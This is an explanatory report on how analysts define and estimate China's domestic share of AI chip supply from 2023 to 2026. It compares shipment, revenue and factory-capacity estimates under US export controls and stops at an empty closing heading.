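# The domestic share of China's AI chip demand, 2023 to 2026

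## What does the domestic share of China's AI chip demand measure?

The domestic share of China's AI chip demand is the fraction of the AI chips supplied to China that comes from Chinese companies. Analysts also call it the localisation ratio or the self-sufficiency ratio. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the Chinese government has pressed companies to buy from domestic suppliers, so the share roughly indicates how far Chinese chips have replaced American ones. Published estimates for the same year differ by tens of percentage points, partly because analysts use different numerators and denominators to calculate a ratio they call by the same name.

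### What an AI chip does

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for training or running AI models. A model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and running it takes an enormous amount of multiplication and addition. A general-purpose processor runs a few streams of instructions quickly, while an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units that perform the same operation at the same time, which suits this work far better. Nvidia's accelerators are still called graphics processing units (GPUs) because they developed from chips originally made to draw video-game images.

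Developers train a model by repeatedly feeding it data, measuring its errors and adjusting its weights to reduce those errors. For a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability of its time, this takes tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. The chips have to exchange results throughout training and do no arithmetic while waiting for data, so training speed depends heavily on the speed of the links between them.

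Inference means running the finished model, and it has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer piece by piece and rereads the model's weights from memory for each piece, so memory speed tends to limit how fast it runs. A chip can therefore be poor at training but good at decode. Nvidia designed one such chip, the H20, for China after the US tightened its export rules in October 2023.

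"Chip" can mean either a die, which is one piece of silicon, or a package, which is the finished device and may hold several dies. In an AI chip package, the logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it store data and feed it to the logic die. Nvidia's Blackwell package has two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910C also has two logic dies, so a shipment of 910Cs looks twice as large when counted in logic dies rather than packages.

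The manufacturing process, or process node, determines how densely a factory can pack transistors onto a die. Nodes have names such as "7 nm", and a smaller number generally means a denser chip. According to Epoch AI, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre on the process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits 113 million on its best process in mass production. A designer limited to the less dense process can use a bigger die to fit more transistors, up to roughly 850 square millimetres, but a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect, and the proportion of usable dies drops steeply as area grows.

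Huawei's current Ascend 950 shows how much memory contributes, because its two versions share the same logic die. The 950PR moves 1.6 terabytes of data per second and is meant for prefill. The 950DT has better memory, moves 4 terabytes per second, and suits memory-intensive work. A ranking by arithmetic speed alone would not capture this difference.

### Who supplies them

Nvidia has supplied most of China's foreign AI chips, with AMD a distant second. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a chip-by-chip tally that relies heavily on Epoch AI's data, estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips and 32,500 of AMD's equivalent, the MI308X.

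Huawei, the telecoms and electronics company, is the largest Chinese supplier. ChinaTalk credits it with roughly 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs since early 2024. T-Head, the chip arm of the e-commerce group Alibaba, is next with an estimated 470,000 chips, followed by Kunlunxin, which belongs to the search company Baidu, with 200,000. Cambricon, a specialist in AI chips, has sold about 170,000, and Hygon, which also makes server processors, about 160,000. Five smaller firms (Enflame, Iluvatar, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren) have each shipped between 12,000 and 80,000. The chips vary widely in speed, and some of the counts stop at mid-2025.

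These companies design chips and mostly pay other companies to manufacture them. MERICS, a German think tank that studies China, notes in its comment *Domestic substitution in AI chips* that they all depend on SMIC's capacity.

### A fraction with two open halves

Written out, the share is simple:

domestic share = AI chips from Chinese suppliers ÷ all AI chips for China

The numerator depends on which chips count as Chinese. Usually, a chip counts if a Chinese company designed and sold it. A stricter definition could also require that a factory in China made the logic die, and a still stricter one that the memory and everything else came from Chinese sources. The Ascend 910C meets the first definition, but a teardown cited by Epoch AI found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. ChinaTalk still counts the 910C as "homegrown" compute, which is reasonable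 for measuring who earns the revenue but misleading for measuring what China could build alone.

The domestic share also depends on whether an analyst counts chips (the unit share), money (the revenue share) or computing power (the compute-weighted share). Suppose Chinese data centres buy 100 chips in a year, 60 Chinese and 40 foreign. Each foreign chip costs twice as much as a Chinese one and is six times as fast. These numbers are invented, but the price and speed ratios are close to those Epoch AI gives for Huawei's 950DT and Nvidia's B300.

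| | Chips | Price per chip | Money spent | Speed per chip | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60 | $20,000 | $1.2 million | 1 | 60 |
| Foreign | 40 | $40,000 | $1.6 million | 6 | 240 |
| Domestic share | 60% | | 43% | | 20% |

A headline could accurately put the domestic share at 60%, 43% or 20%, depending on whether it counts chips or weights them by price or speed. If *u* is the domestic share of units and *r* is the Chinese chip's price or speed as a fraction of the foreign chip's, the weighted share is *ur* / (*ur* + 1 − *u*). When *u* is 0.6, the weighted share is 43% if *r* is one half and 20% if *r* is one sixth.

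Weighting by computing power can also raise the domestic share, because *r* can exceed 1. The H20 has fast memory but slow arithmetic, and on ChinaTalk's numbers a 910C has about five times the H20's rated speed. In a mix of sixty 910Cs and forty H20s, the 910Cs would be 60% of the chips but supply nearly 90% of the rated computing power. The weighted share therefore depends as much on which foreign chips China could buy that year as on how good the Chinese chips were.

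The denominator is harder to measure. Sales are the easiest to trace, since the foreign sellers are public companies whose filings give a fair idea of Chinese purchases. But sales fall short of demand when buyers cannot get what they want, and MERICS judged the projected output of Huawei and SMIC to be only a fraction of China's demand. If the buyers in the example wanted 150 chips and got 100, Chinese suppliers made 60% of the sales but met only 40% of the demand. If either government then blocks half of the foreign chips, the Chinese share of sales rises to 75% with no extra Chinese chips, while the share of demand met stays at 40%. A rising share of sales is therefore weak evidence of rising Chinese production unless the total is also known.

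A third option for the denominator is all the computing power in use at a given date, rather than a year's sales. ChinaTalk estimates this total in H100-equivalents, a unit that counts each chip by its rated speed relative to Nvidia's H100. It attributes about 460,000 to legal imports, 452,000 to smuggled chips, 904,000 to Chinese chipmakers and 1.03 million to computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. The Chinese chipmakers' share is 66% if the denominator includes only their chips and legal imports, 50% if it also includes smuggled chips, and 32% if rented computing power is added as well. The smuggling and rental figures come from simulations with very wide ranges (600,000 to 1.8 million for rentals), so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the choice of what to include clearly changes the share by tens of percentage points.

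Even a sale can be hard to assign to a country. Nvidia assigns revenue to the region where its direct customer has its headquarters, and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, US licences are understood to allow each approved Chinese buyer up to 100,000 of Nvidia's H200s, which are much stronger than the H20, but most of that allowance has to stay outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

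Nvidia's revenue does not settle how many H200s to count. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, a tenth of Epoch AI's rough price for a B300, so the revenue figure and the warehouse figure are very unlikely to cover the same chips. An analyst could defensibly count anywhere from a few tens of thousands of H200s to well over half a million in the denominator for 2026.

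### The US controls and the chips made to fit them

American export rules have largely determined which foreign chips could be counted in the denominator. Nvidia has repeatedly designed a chip to fit under the current limit, and the US government has then changed it.

- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, with effect from 21 October, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) set out. Nvidia could no longer freely sell its A100 and H100, and offered China the A800 and H800 instead. These had about the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the cut as from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second for both; CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* has 300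 for the H800. Both figures are under the 600 limit.

- October 2023: New rules took account of a chip's total processing performance and its performance per unit of area, which put the A800 and H800 off limits too. Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023) summed up the message to chip designers as "don't even bother". Nvidia bothered. The following month it announced the H20, with about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power and unusually fast memory for its speed.

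- December 2024: The US extended its controls to HBM, a part that Chinese chip designers need for their own products.

- April 2025: On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China now required a licence. Nvidia (2025) took a $4.5 billion charge on stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship a further $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter. (The Congressional Research Service dates this control to May, but Nvidia received the notice and its date is the safer one.) Washington began to license some H20 sales again in August, and officials said they expected at least 15% of the revenue.

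- December 2025 to February 2026: President Trump announced on 8 December that the US would allow H200 sales to China. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) moved the H200 and AMD's MI325X to case-by-case review, where previously the government had presumed it would refuse. The conditions, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes, include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a 25% tariff when the chips arrive there. Licences for small quantities followed in February, but by late April Nvidia had earned nothing from them.

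- August to November 2026: The first H200s under the new arrangement reached China in August. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Two days later a further US rule took effect, this time on rented computing power. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

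## How are the estimates built, and what do they show for 2023 to 2026?

Most published estimates of the domestic share come from market-research firms and investment banks. They sell the full reports to clients, so the public usually sees only a few numbers in news stories, often without their definitions. IDC, an American market-research firm, counts the chips that each vendor ships. Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimates in dollars how much Chinese buyers want to spend and how much suppliers can deliver. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, bases its estimate largely on how many chips China's factories can make. For 2026, or the first half of it, the three methods give domestic shares of about 64%, 80% and 41%.

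### Counting shipments

IDC counts data-centre accelerators. It estimates how many each vendor delivered in China, then uses those figures to calculate shares of the total. Trackers of this kind typically rely on vendors' disclosures and on conversations with distributors and server makers, and outsiders can't check the individual figures behind the result.

The 2025 figures below come from *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), a Reuters story in Khaleej Times. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), except the total, which comes from *大厂醒悟了，卷模型不如卖芯片* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网.

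| Vendor | 2025, units | 2025, share | First half of 2026, units | First half of 2026, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| AMD | 160,000 | 4% | – | – |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | – | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | – | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | – | 4% |
| Hygon | about 83,000 | 2% | – | 3% |
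| Other Chinese vendors | about 258,000 | 6% | – | – |
| All vendors | about 4 million | 100% | 2.008 million | 100% |

Chinese vendors shipped 1.65 million cards in 2025, a domestic share of 41%. Huawei made about half of those cards.

For the first half of 2026, the Reuters story gave shares for individual vendors but no Chinese total. 中金在线's *AI芯片行业* (2026), an industry overview on a Chinese financial site, puts the total at about 64% without saying who calculated it. IDC's other numbers allow a rough check. The five Chinese vendors in the table add up to 47%, and Nvidia's 34% limits the Chinese total to at most 66%. The remaining 19% belongs to AMD and the smaller Chinese vendors. If AMD kept selling about 80,000 chips per half-year, as it did in 2025, it had 4% of the market and the domestic share was 62%. For the domestic share to reach 64%, AMD's sales would have had to fall by about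 half.

Either way, the smaller Chinese vendors must have shipped 300,000 chips or more in six months, compared with about 258,000 in all of 2025. That is very fast growth, but IDC's split by chip type makes it plausible. IDC counted 991,000 GPUs, of which 678,000 came from Nvidia and the other 313,000 from AMD and Chinese GPU makers. So 64% looks believable, though perhaps a point or two high.

IDC's growth rates also make it possible to work backwards to the first half of 2025. Nvidia's shipments fell 44% over the year, so it must have shipped about 1.21 million chips in that earlier half. According to 中金在线, GPU shipments fell 26% and shipments of other accelerators, such as Huawei's Ascend, rose by nearly 80%, which implies a total of about 1.9 million. Nvidia's share was then about 64% in the first half of 2025, 47% in the second half and 34% in the first half of 2026. (This assumes that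 IDC kept the same definitions. The 2025 story speaks of cards and the Chinese stories on 2026 of chips, so it may not have.)

On those numbers, the market grew only from 1.9 to 2.0 million chips. Vendors other than Nvidia (the Chinese vendors and AMD) nearly doubled their shipments, from about 0.69 to 1.33 million, and their share rose from 36% to 66%. If Nvidia's shipments had held steady, that share would have reached only 52%. About half of the increase in share therefore came from the other vendors shipping more chips, and the other half from Nvidia shipping fewer.

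Nvidia's 678,000 is the weakest number in the count. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not specify which products the number covers or whether it includes top-end chips such as the B200 and B300. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, Nvidia officially shipped no new accelerators to Chinese clients in the first half of the year, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that its market share in China was zero. The 678,000 chips could be stock that distributors already held, weaker cards that need no licence, smuggled chips, or some mixture.

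Enough chips are smuggled into China to affect these estimates. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the power demand of restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Allowing 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, which is reasonable with servers and cooling included, that means between 750,000 and a million chips. This is a running total rather than six months' supply, and IDC may have counted some of them already. If IDC missed 300,000 in the first half of 2026, the domestic share would fall from 64% to 56%. If Huang was right and none of the 678,000 chips should have been counted, it would rise to 97%.

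The domestic share also depends on which products are counted. 中金在线 gives a separate share for "general-purpose GPUs": 3.2% in 2023, 3.6% in 2024 and a forecast 9.6% in 2026. This category evidently leaves out most of what Huawei and its peers sell. The same article forecasts that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips will pass 40% in 2026. It therefore contains three different figures for all or part of 2026: 64%, "over 40%" and 9.6%.

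### Adding up dollars

In July 2025, Bernstein's *China AI* (Lin, Rasgon and Zhu, 2025) first estimated how much Chinese companies would spend on AI chips that year if they could buy freely under the rules of early 2025, and then how much of that demand suppliers could meet. Part of the evidence came from "channel checks", meaning conversations with people in the supply chain. These are more informative in China than in a market with many small buyers, because ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu accounted for more than 80% of demand for Nvidia's H20 in 2024.

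The estimate for 2025 goes as follows.

1. Before the US stopped H20 sales in April, Bernstein expected demand of $39.5 billion. Chinese vendors would supply 37% of it, or about $14.6 billion.
2. The ban would remove $16.8 billion of H20 sales.
3. Washington then signalled that sales could resume. With about four months left to restart production and deliver, Nvidia could recover $10.5 billion.
4. A new and weaker Nvidia chip, the B30, would add $2.8 billion from September, and AMD about $1 billion.
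5. Chinese vendors would keep $1.5 billion of extra sales that they had won because of the ban.

Bernstein puts the resulting supply at $37 billion, $2.5 billion short of demand. But the listed items add up to $38.5 billion, and they match the stated total only without the extra $1.5 billion for Chinese vendors. The domestic share of supply is between 40% and 44%, depending on how that item is treated. Bernstein's 37% was a share of demand before the ban, so it shouldn't be taken as the firm's final view of 2025.

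These dollar figures depend on prices and on official decisions. When chips are scarce, a vendor can raise its prices and gain revenue share without shipping more. Buyers who expect a shortage may also place the same order with two suppliers, which makes demand look bigger than it is. In this estimate, all the foreign sales after April 2025 rested on guesses about what Washington and Beijing would allow. Nvidia's sales alone could have exceeded the forecast by $3 billion if production restarted faster.

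Lin and colleagues estimated that the domestic share would rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, as Chinese chips improved and Chinese factories added 7 nm capacity.

By December 2025 Bernstein had raised its forecast for Chinese vendors. TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) reports that the firm now expected Nvidia to hold 8% of the market in 2026 and AMD about 12%, which leaves about 80% for Chinese vendors, including roughly 50% for Huawei. KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer*, a Nikkei Asia story, also gives a total of around 80%. In July the firm had not expected Chinese vendors to pass 55% until 2027 or later.

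Reports of Bernstein's figure for 2025 conflict. TMTPost says Nvidia's share fell from 66% in 2024 to 54% in 2025. Tom's Hardware also starts from 66% and ends at 8%, but gives 40% for 2025. Chinese vendors therefore had at most 46% that year by TMTPost's figure and at most 60% by Tom's Hardware's, and AMD's share must still be subtracted from both. Tom's Hardware dates its figures to early 2026, so Bernstein may have revised its estimate between the two reports, but neither story reproduces the firm's own table. The 46% figure is more consistent with IDC's 41%.

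Bernstein's July model forecast an 8% share for Nvidia in 2026, but IDC put the company's share at 34% for the first half. IDC counts chips and Bernstein's model was in dollars, so the figures are only loosely comparable, but the difference in units probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Either Nvidia's chips kept reaching China in volumes that Bernstein had ruled out, or IDC counted something that Bernstein would not.

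### Working from factory output

A third approach estimates how many chips Chinese factories can make. Morgan Stanley puts the domestic share at about 20% in 2023 and 41% in 2026. The Vietnamese financial site index.vn reports the bank's figures as 33% for 2024 and 76% for 2030, along with its forecasts of factory capacity. Chinese factories processed about 8,000 wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into dies) a month in 2023 on lines at 12 nm and below. Morgan Stanley expects 20,000 a month by 2027, 42,000 by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030, with yield, the proportion of dies that work, improving to around 50%.

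This is a share of revenue, although the report does not make that clear. index.vn describes China's AI chip market as growing from $6 billion in 2024 to $51 billion in 2030, then says the GPU market will reach $67 billion. $51 billion is 76% of $67 billion, so the smaller figure is almost certainly Chinese vendors' revenue and the larger one the whole market's.

The example below converts wafers to finished chips in several steps. The wafer total and the yield are Morgan Stanley's figures, while the die size, the share of wafers used for AI and the packaging loss are round-number assumptions.

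1. **Wafers for AI chips.** Take the 20,000 wafers a month that the bank expects by 2027. Phone processors and other products need the same production lines, so suppose that AI chips get half, or 10,000.

2. **Dies per wafer.** A standard wafer is 300 mm across and has an area of about 70,700 mm². Dividing by a large logic die of 650 mm² gives 108, but rectangular dies waste space around the edge of a round wafer. A common approximation for a wafer of diameter *d* and a die of area *S* is

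   dies per wafer = π*d*² / 4*S* − π*d* / √(2*S*)

   which gives 82.

3. **Yield.** Suppose that defects land on the wafer at random and that a single defect ruins a die. The probability that a die has no defects is then

   *Y* = exp(−*A* × *D*)

   where *A* is the die's area in square centimetres and *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre. For a die of 6.5 cm², a yield of 50% requires a defect density of about 0.107. Each wafer then has 41 good dies, and 10,000 wafers have 410,000.

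4. **Packages.** A chip such as Huawei's 910C has two logic dies, so 410,000 dies make 205,000 chips. If packaging and final testing lose 10% of them, about 184,500 remain each month, or 2.2 million a year.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Good dies per wafer | Finished chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 2.2 million |
| 20% more wafers for AI | 41 | 2.7 million |
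| 20% lower defect density | 47 | 2.5 million |
| 20% smaller die | 61 | 3.3 million |
| Twice the defect density | 21 | 1.1 million |

For a given percentage change, die size has the strongest effect on the number of chips, because a smaller die lets more chips fit on each wafer and raises the yield. But the chip count overstates the gain, since a die that is 20% smaller also holds about 20% fewer transistors. That reduction would increase the number of chips by nearly half but the amount of working silicon by less than a fifth.

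Analysts can also measure a die by opening up a chip, so they seldom get its size badly wrong. Chipmakers keep defect density secret, which in practice makes it a much bigger source of error. At 0.05 defects per square centimetre, the factories in the example would produce 3.2 million chips a year, and at 0.3 they would produce 0.6 million. Defect density matters more as yield falls. Once yield drops below about 37%, cutting defect density by a small percentage adds more chips than increasing the number of wafers by the same percentage.

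The split between AI chips and everything else is about as uncertain. If Huawei makes more phones, AI chip output falls even if factory capacity stays the same. The yield rule is also too strict for many AI chips. Designers include spare arithmetic units and can switch off faulty ones, so a die with one defect may still be good enough to sell.

To turn a chip count into a domestic share, the analyst has to multiply it by a price and divide by the forecast for Chinese buyers' total spending, so any error in that forecast carries over to the share. Factory output can also differ from sales in a given year. A count of wafers made in China misses the TSMC dies in chips such as the 910C, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory can delay the assembly of working dies into finished chips.

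Morgan Stanley lowered its forecast of the domestic share in 2030 from 76% to about 70% in a mid-2026 edition, which 杨 describes in *大摩重磅报告*. But it raised its forecast of Chinese vendors' sales that year from $51 billion to around $64 billion, in a market of $91 billion.

虎嗅网 quotes another capacity-based estimate, from an unnamed institution, that SMIC's N+2 process, its 7 nm-class technology, will supply about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026. That total is close to twice the 1.3 million chips that Chinese vendors shipped in the first half of the year, if the 64% figure is right, so the two estimates are of the same order of magnitude. Huawei has reserved about 43% of the capacity under a five-year contract, and Cambricon has 9% to 11%. The same institution puts demand for Chinese AI chips at 4.2 million, so Chinese suppliers could meet about 62% of the demand for their own chips. This is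 not the domestic share of China's total AI chip demand, because the 4.2 million excludes demand for foreign chips.

### TrendForce and DIGITIMES

TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, has given at least three figures for 2026. Around the start of the year, CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* quoted TrendForce's projection that the domestic share would reach 50%. In June, the firm expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026 (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*), which implies that the domestic share would rise from 66% to 79%. In August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that domestic products would take nearly 90% of the high-end AI chip market.

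The increase from 79% to nearly 90% may come mostly from a change in what is measured, from all AI servers to high-end chips. TrendForce's June figures for 2026 put "domestic chip suppliers" such as Huawei and Cambricon at 56%, and separately list the custom chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves at 23%. Quoting 56% as the domestic share therefore leaves out nearly a third of the Chinese chips.

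TrendForce's 66% for 2025 is harder to reconcile with IDC's 41%, because both describe a year that had already ended. Tom's Hardware obscures the disagreement by mistakenly crediting TrendForce for a table of vendors' 2025 shipments. The numbers are IDC's, including the 812,000 chips for Huawei, and they give Nvidia 55%, while TrendForce's own figures leave 34% for all foreign suppliers combined. Neither firm has confirmed the other's count.

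DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with a research arm, counts chips but does not calculate a domestic share. In April 2026, its *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecast that Chinese vendors would ship 2.123 million high-end cloud accelerators during the year, 136% more than in 2025. That implies they shipped about 900,000 in 2025, a little over half of IDC's count of 1.65 million. DIGITIMES evidently considers many of the cards in IDC's count less than high-end. It also expects faster growth than TrendForce, which forecast an increase of more than 83% for high-end Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

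Two different claims of "over 50%" are associated with DIGITIMES. Its own April forecast has Huawei alone taking more than half of the domestic market. In July, its article *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026) reported a Goldman Sachs forecast that Chinese chips as a whole could pass 50% of shipments in 2026. Goldman Sachs was summarising information from an industry conference in China.

### The estimates side by side

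All the series that span several years show the domestic share rising. The broad ones are similar at first, at 17% to 20% in 2023 and about a third in 2024, but differ more after that. In the table, "at most" marks a figure calculated by subtracting Nvidia's share from 100%, so counting AMD's sales would lower it. "Actual" means that the firm made its estimate after the period ended, not that anyone audited the number.

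| Source | Date issued | Year described | Unit counted | Domestic share | Actual or forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 2023 | Dollars | 17% | Actual |
| Morgan Stanley | By mid-2026 | 2023 | Dollars | About 20% | Actual |
| 中金在线, general-purpose GPUs only | November 2026 | 2023 | Not stated | 3.2% | Actual |
| Morgan Stanley, in index.vn | By mid-2026 | 2024 | Dollars | 33% | Actual |
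| Bernstein, in TMTPost | December 2025 | 2024 | Not stated | At most 34% | Actual |
| Bernstein, Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 2025 | Dollars | 37% of demand before the H20 ban; 40–44% of supply after it | Forecast |
| Bernstein, in TMTPost | December 2025 | 2025 | Not stated | At most 46% | Forecast |
| Bernstein, in Tom's Hardware | Early 2026 | 2025 | Not stated | At most 60% | Actual |
| IDC, in Khaleej Times | April 2026 | 2025 | Cards | 41% | Actual |
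| TrendForce, in Deng | June 2026 | 2025 | Share of AI server market | 66% | Actual |
| IDC data, total from 中金在线 | October–November 2026 | First half of 2026 | Chips | About 64% | Actual |
| Morgan Stanley | By mid-2026 | 2026 | Dollars | 41% | Forecast |
| TrendForce, in CSIS | Around the start of 2026 | 2026 | Not stated | 50% | Forecast |
| Goldman Sachs, in DIGITIMES | July 2026 | 2026 | Shipments | Over 50% | Forecast |
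| TrendForce, in Deng | June 2026 | 2026 | Share of AI server market | 79% | Forecast |
| Bernstein, in KrASIA | December 2025 | 2026 | Not stated | About 80% | Forecast |
| TrendForce, high-end chips only | August 2026 | 2026 | Not stated | Nearly 90% | Forecast |
| 中金在线, general-purpose GPUs only | November 2026 | 2026 | Not stated | 9.6% | Forecast |

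## Why do estimates for the same year disagree?

By IDC's count, Nvidia had 34% of the Chinese market in the first half of 2026. Bernstein had forecast 8% for the whole year, and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in May that the share was zero. Nvidia's own accounts help to explain how well-informed people could give such different figures.

### What Nvidia reported

In *Segment Information* in its annual accounts, Nvidia reports its revenue from customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong, for all products combined. It also comments separately on its sales of licensed AI chips to China in its quarterly results, and the last three rows give those figures for 2026.

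| Period | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Year to 28 January 2024 | All products | $12.3 billion |
| Year to 26 January 2025 | All products | $25.0 billion |
| Year to 25 January 2026 | All products | $19.7 billion |
| Quarter to 26 April 2026 | Licensed H200s | None |
| Quarter to 26 July 2026 | Licensed H200s | Under $0.9 billion |
| Quarter to 25 October 2026 | Licensed chips of the H200's generation | $2.4 billion |

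The July figure is an upper limit. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) put these shipments at less than 1% of the company's $89 billion data-centre revenue. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US Commerce Department official, said in mid-July that deliveries had begun in very limited numbers, so the first H200s may have arrived a few weeks before August. Even the $2.4 billion was only about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter.

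The annual totals are a poor measure of how many AI chips entered China. They include gaming cards and would also include chips that a Chinese company bought for a data centre in Malaysia. They could omit chips that Nvidia sold to a Taiwanese server maker with a Chinese customer.

Huang's zero was accurate in the narrow sense that Nvidia had booked no revenue from licensed H200s when he said it. He also had a reason to stress the point, because he was lobbying for looser controls and, as 凤凰网 notes, often complained that they handed a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei.

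Bernstein's 8% looks about right for licensed chips measured in dollars. Nvidia has stopped these shipments, so its 2026 sales should total no more than about $3.3 billion. That is 7% of Huang's $50 billion market, or 8% of the $39.5 billion that Bernstein expected Chinese buyers to want in 2025. Bernstein was partly lucky, because Beijing could have let in many more H200s.

Nvidia's licensed sales are far too small to explain IDC's 34%. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 990,000 cards to China in the second half of 2025 and 678,000 in the first half of 2026, or 1.67 million in twelve months. Over nearly the same period, its licensed AI chip sales to China were worth less than $1 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter to July 2025, and sales under the licences that Washington granted that August came to only about $60 million.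 Sales of the H200 added at most $0.9 billion. Divided among 1.67 million cards, the total would be less than $600 a card, while a B300 costs roughly $40,000, so nearly all of the cards must have been something other than these licensed AI chips.

### Which cards count

Smuggling can't account for all of them. Even if all the restricted Nvidia chips in China, at most about a million, had arrived in those twelve months, about 670,000 cards would remain unexplained. Some may be H20s that distributors bought before the April 2025 ban and delivered later. The rest are probably weaker cards that need no licence, such as workstation cards. Nvidia makes these for engineers' and designers' computers, but they can also run AI models in a server.

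IDC did not specify which products it counted, but Khaleej Times describes IDC's 2025 figure as a share of the "AI accelerator server market". That definition could include a workstation card in a server but not the same card in a desktop computer.

Excluding the weaker cards could also reconcile IDC with TrendForce, which put the domestic share at 66% in 2025 and forecast 79% for 2026. IDC's 1.65 million Chinese cards would make up 66% of the 2025 market if only about 690,000 of Nvidia's 2.2 million cards were counted. For the first half of 2026, the same calculation with TrendForce's full-year forecast would count only about 300,000 of Nvidia's 678,000 cards. So the two firms could agree on Chinese shipments and still be 15 to 25 points apart on the share. TrendForce has not published the chip counts needed to confirm this.

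A stricter definition lowers the Chinese count too. DIGITIMES's count of "high-end" chips implies about 0.9 million Chinese accelerators in 2025, 750,000 fewer than IDC counted. The effect on the domestic share depends on how many foreign cards the same definition excludes. With 0.9 million Chinese cards, 160,000 from AMD and all 2.2 million from Nvidia, the domestic share for 2025 would be 28%. If only 690,000 of the Nvidia cards were high-end, it would be 51%.

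### Cards, money and dies

A count of units gives a workstation card the same weight as Huawei's best accelerator. Bernstein's figures can be used to estimate roughly how much this matters. Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had roughly 40% of the Chinese market in 2025, according to the Associated Press story *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). If these are revenue shares, as in Bernstein's July 2025 model, dividing them by IDC's unit shares gives the relative value of each vendor's average card, which can then be applied to IDC's count for 2026.

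| | IDC, 2025 units | Bernstein, 2025 | Value per card (market average = 1) | IDC, first half of 2026 units | Same, weighted by value | Bernstein's forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 40% | 0.73 | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| Huawei | 20% | 40% | 1.97 | 28% | 50% | 50% |
| All others | 25% | 20% | 0.81 | 38% | 28% | 42% |

Weighting by value cuts Nvidia's share from 34% to 22%, which closes nearly half of the gap with Bernstein. It also brings Huawei's share to 50%, the same as Bernstein's forecast, but the inputs are so rough that the exact match is a coincidence. The calculation assumes relative prices stayed the same between the two years.

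The values per card also suggest that many of the Nvidia cards IDC counted were cheap. They imply that the average Nvidia card sold for little more than a third of the price of a Huawei card, even though Nvidia's leading AI chips cost more than Huawei's. Nvidia's accounts provide further evidence. If all of the $19.7 billion in the year to January 2026 had been spent on IDC's 2.2 million cards, the average price would have been about $8,900, although sales booked outside China could raise that average.

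Confusing dies with finished chips can cause a similar error. Each 910C has two dies, so if an analyst mistook 812,000 dies for 812,000 finished 910Cs, the true number of chips would be 406,000, and the domestic share for 2025 would be 35% rather than 41%. IDC counts cards, so it probably avoids this mistake. The mistake is more likely when someone compares a shipment count with an estimate of factory output, which starts from dies.

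### Chips that a company makes for itself

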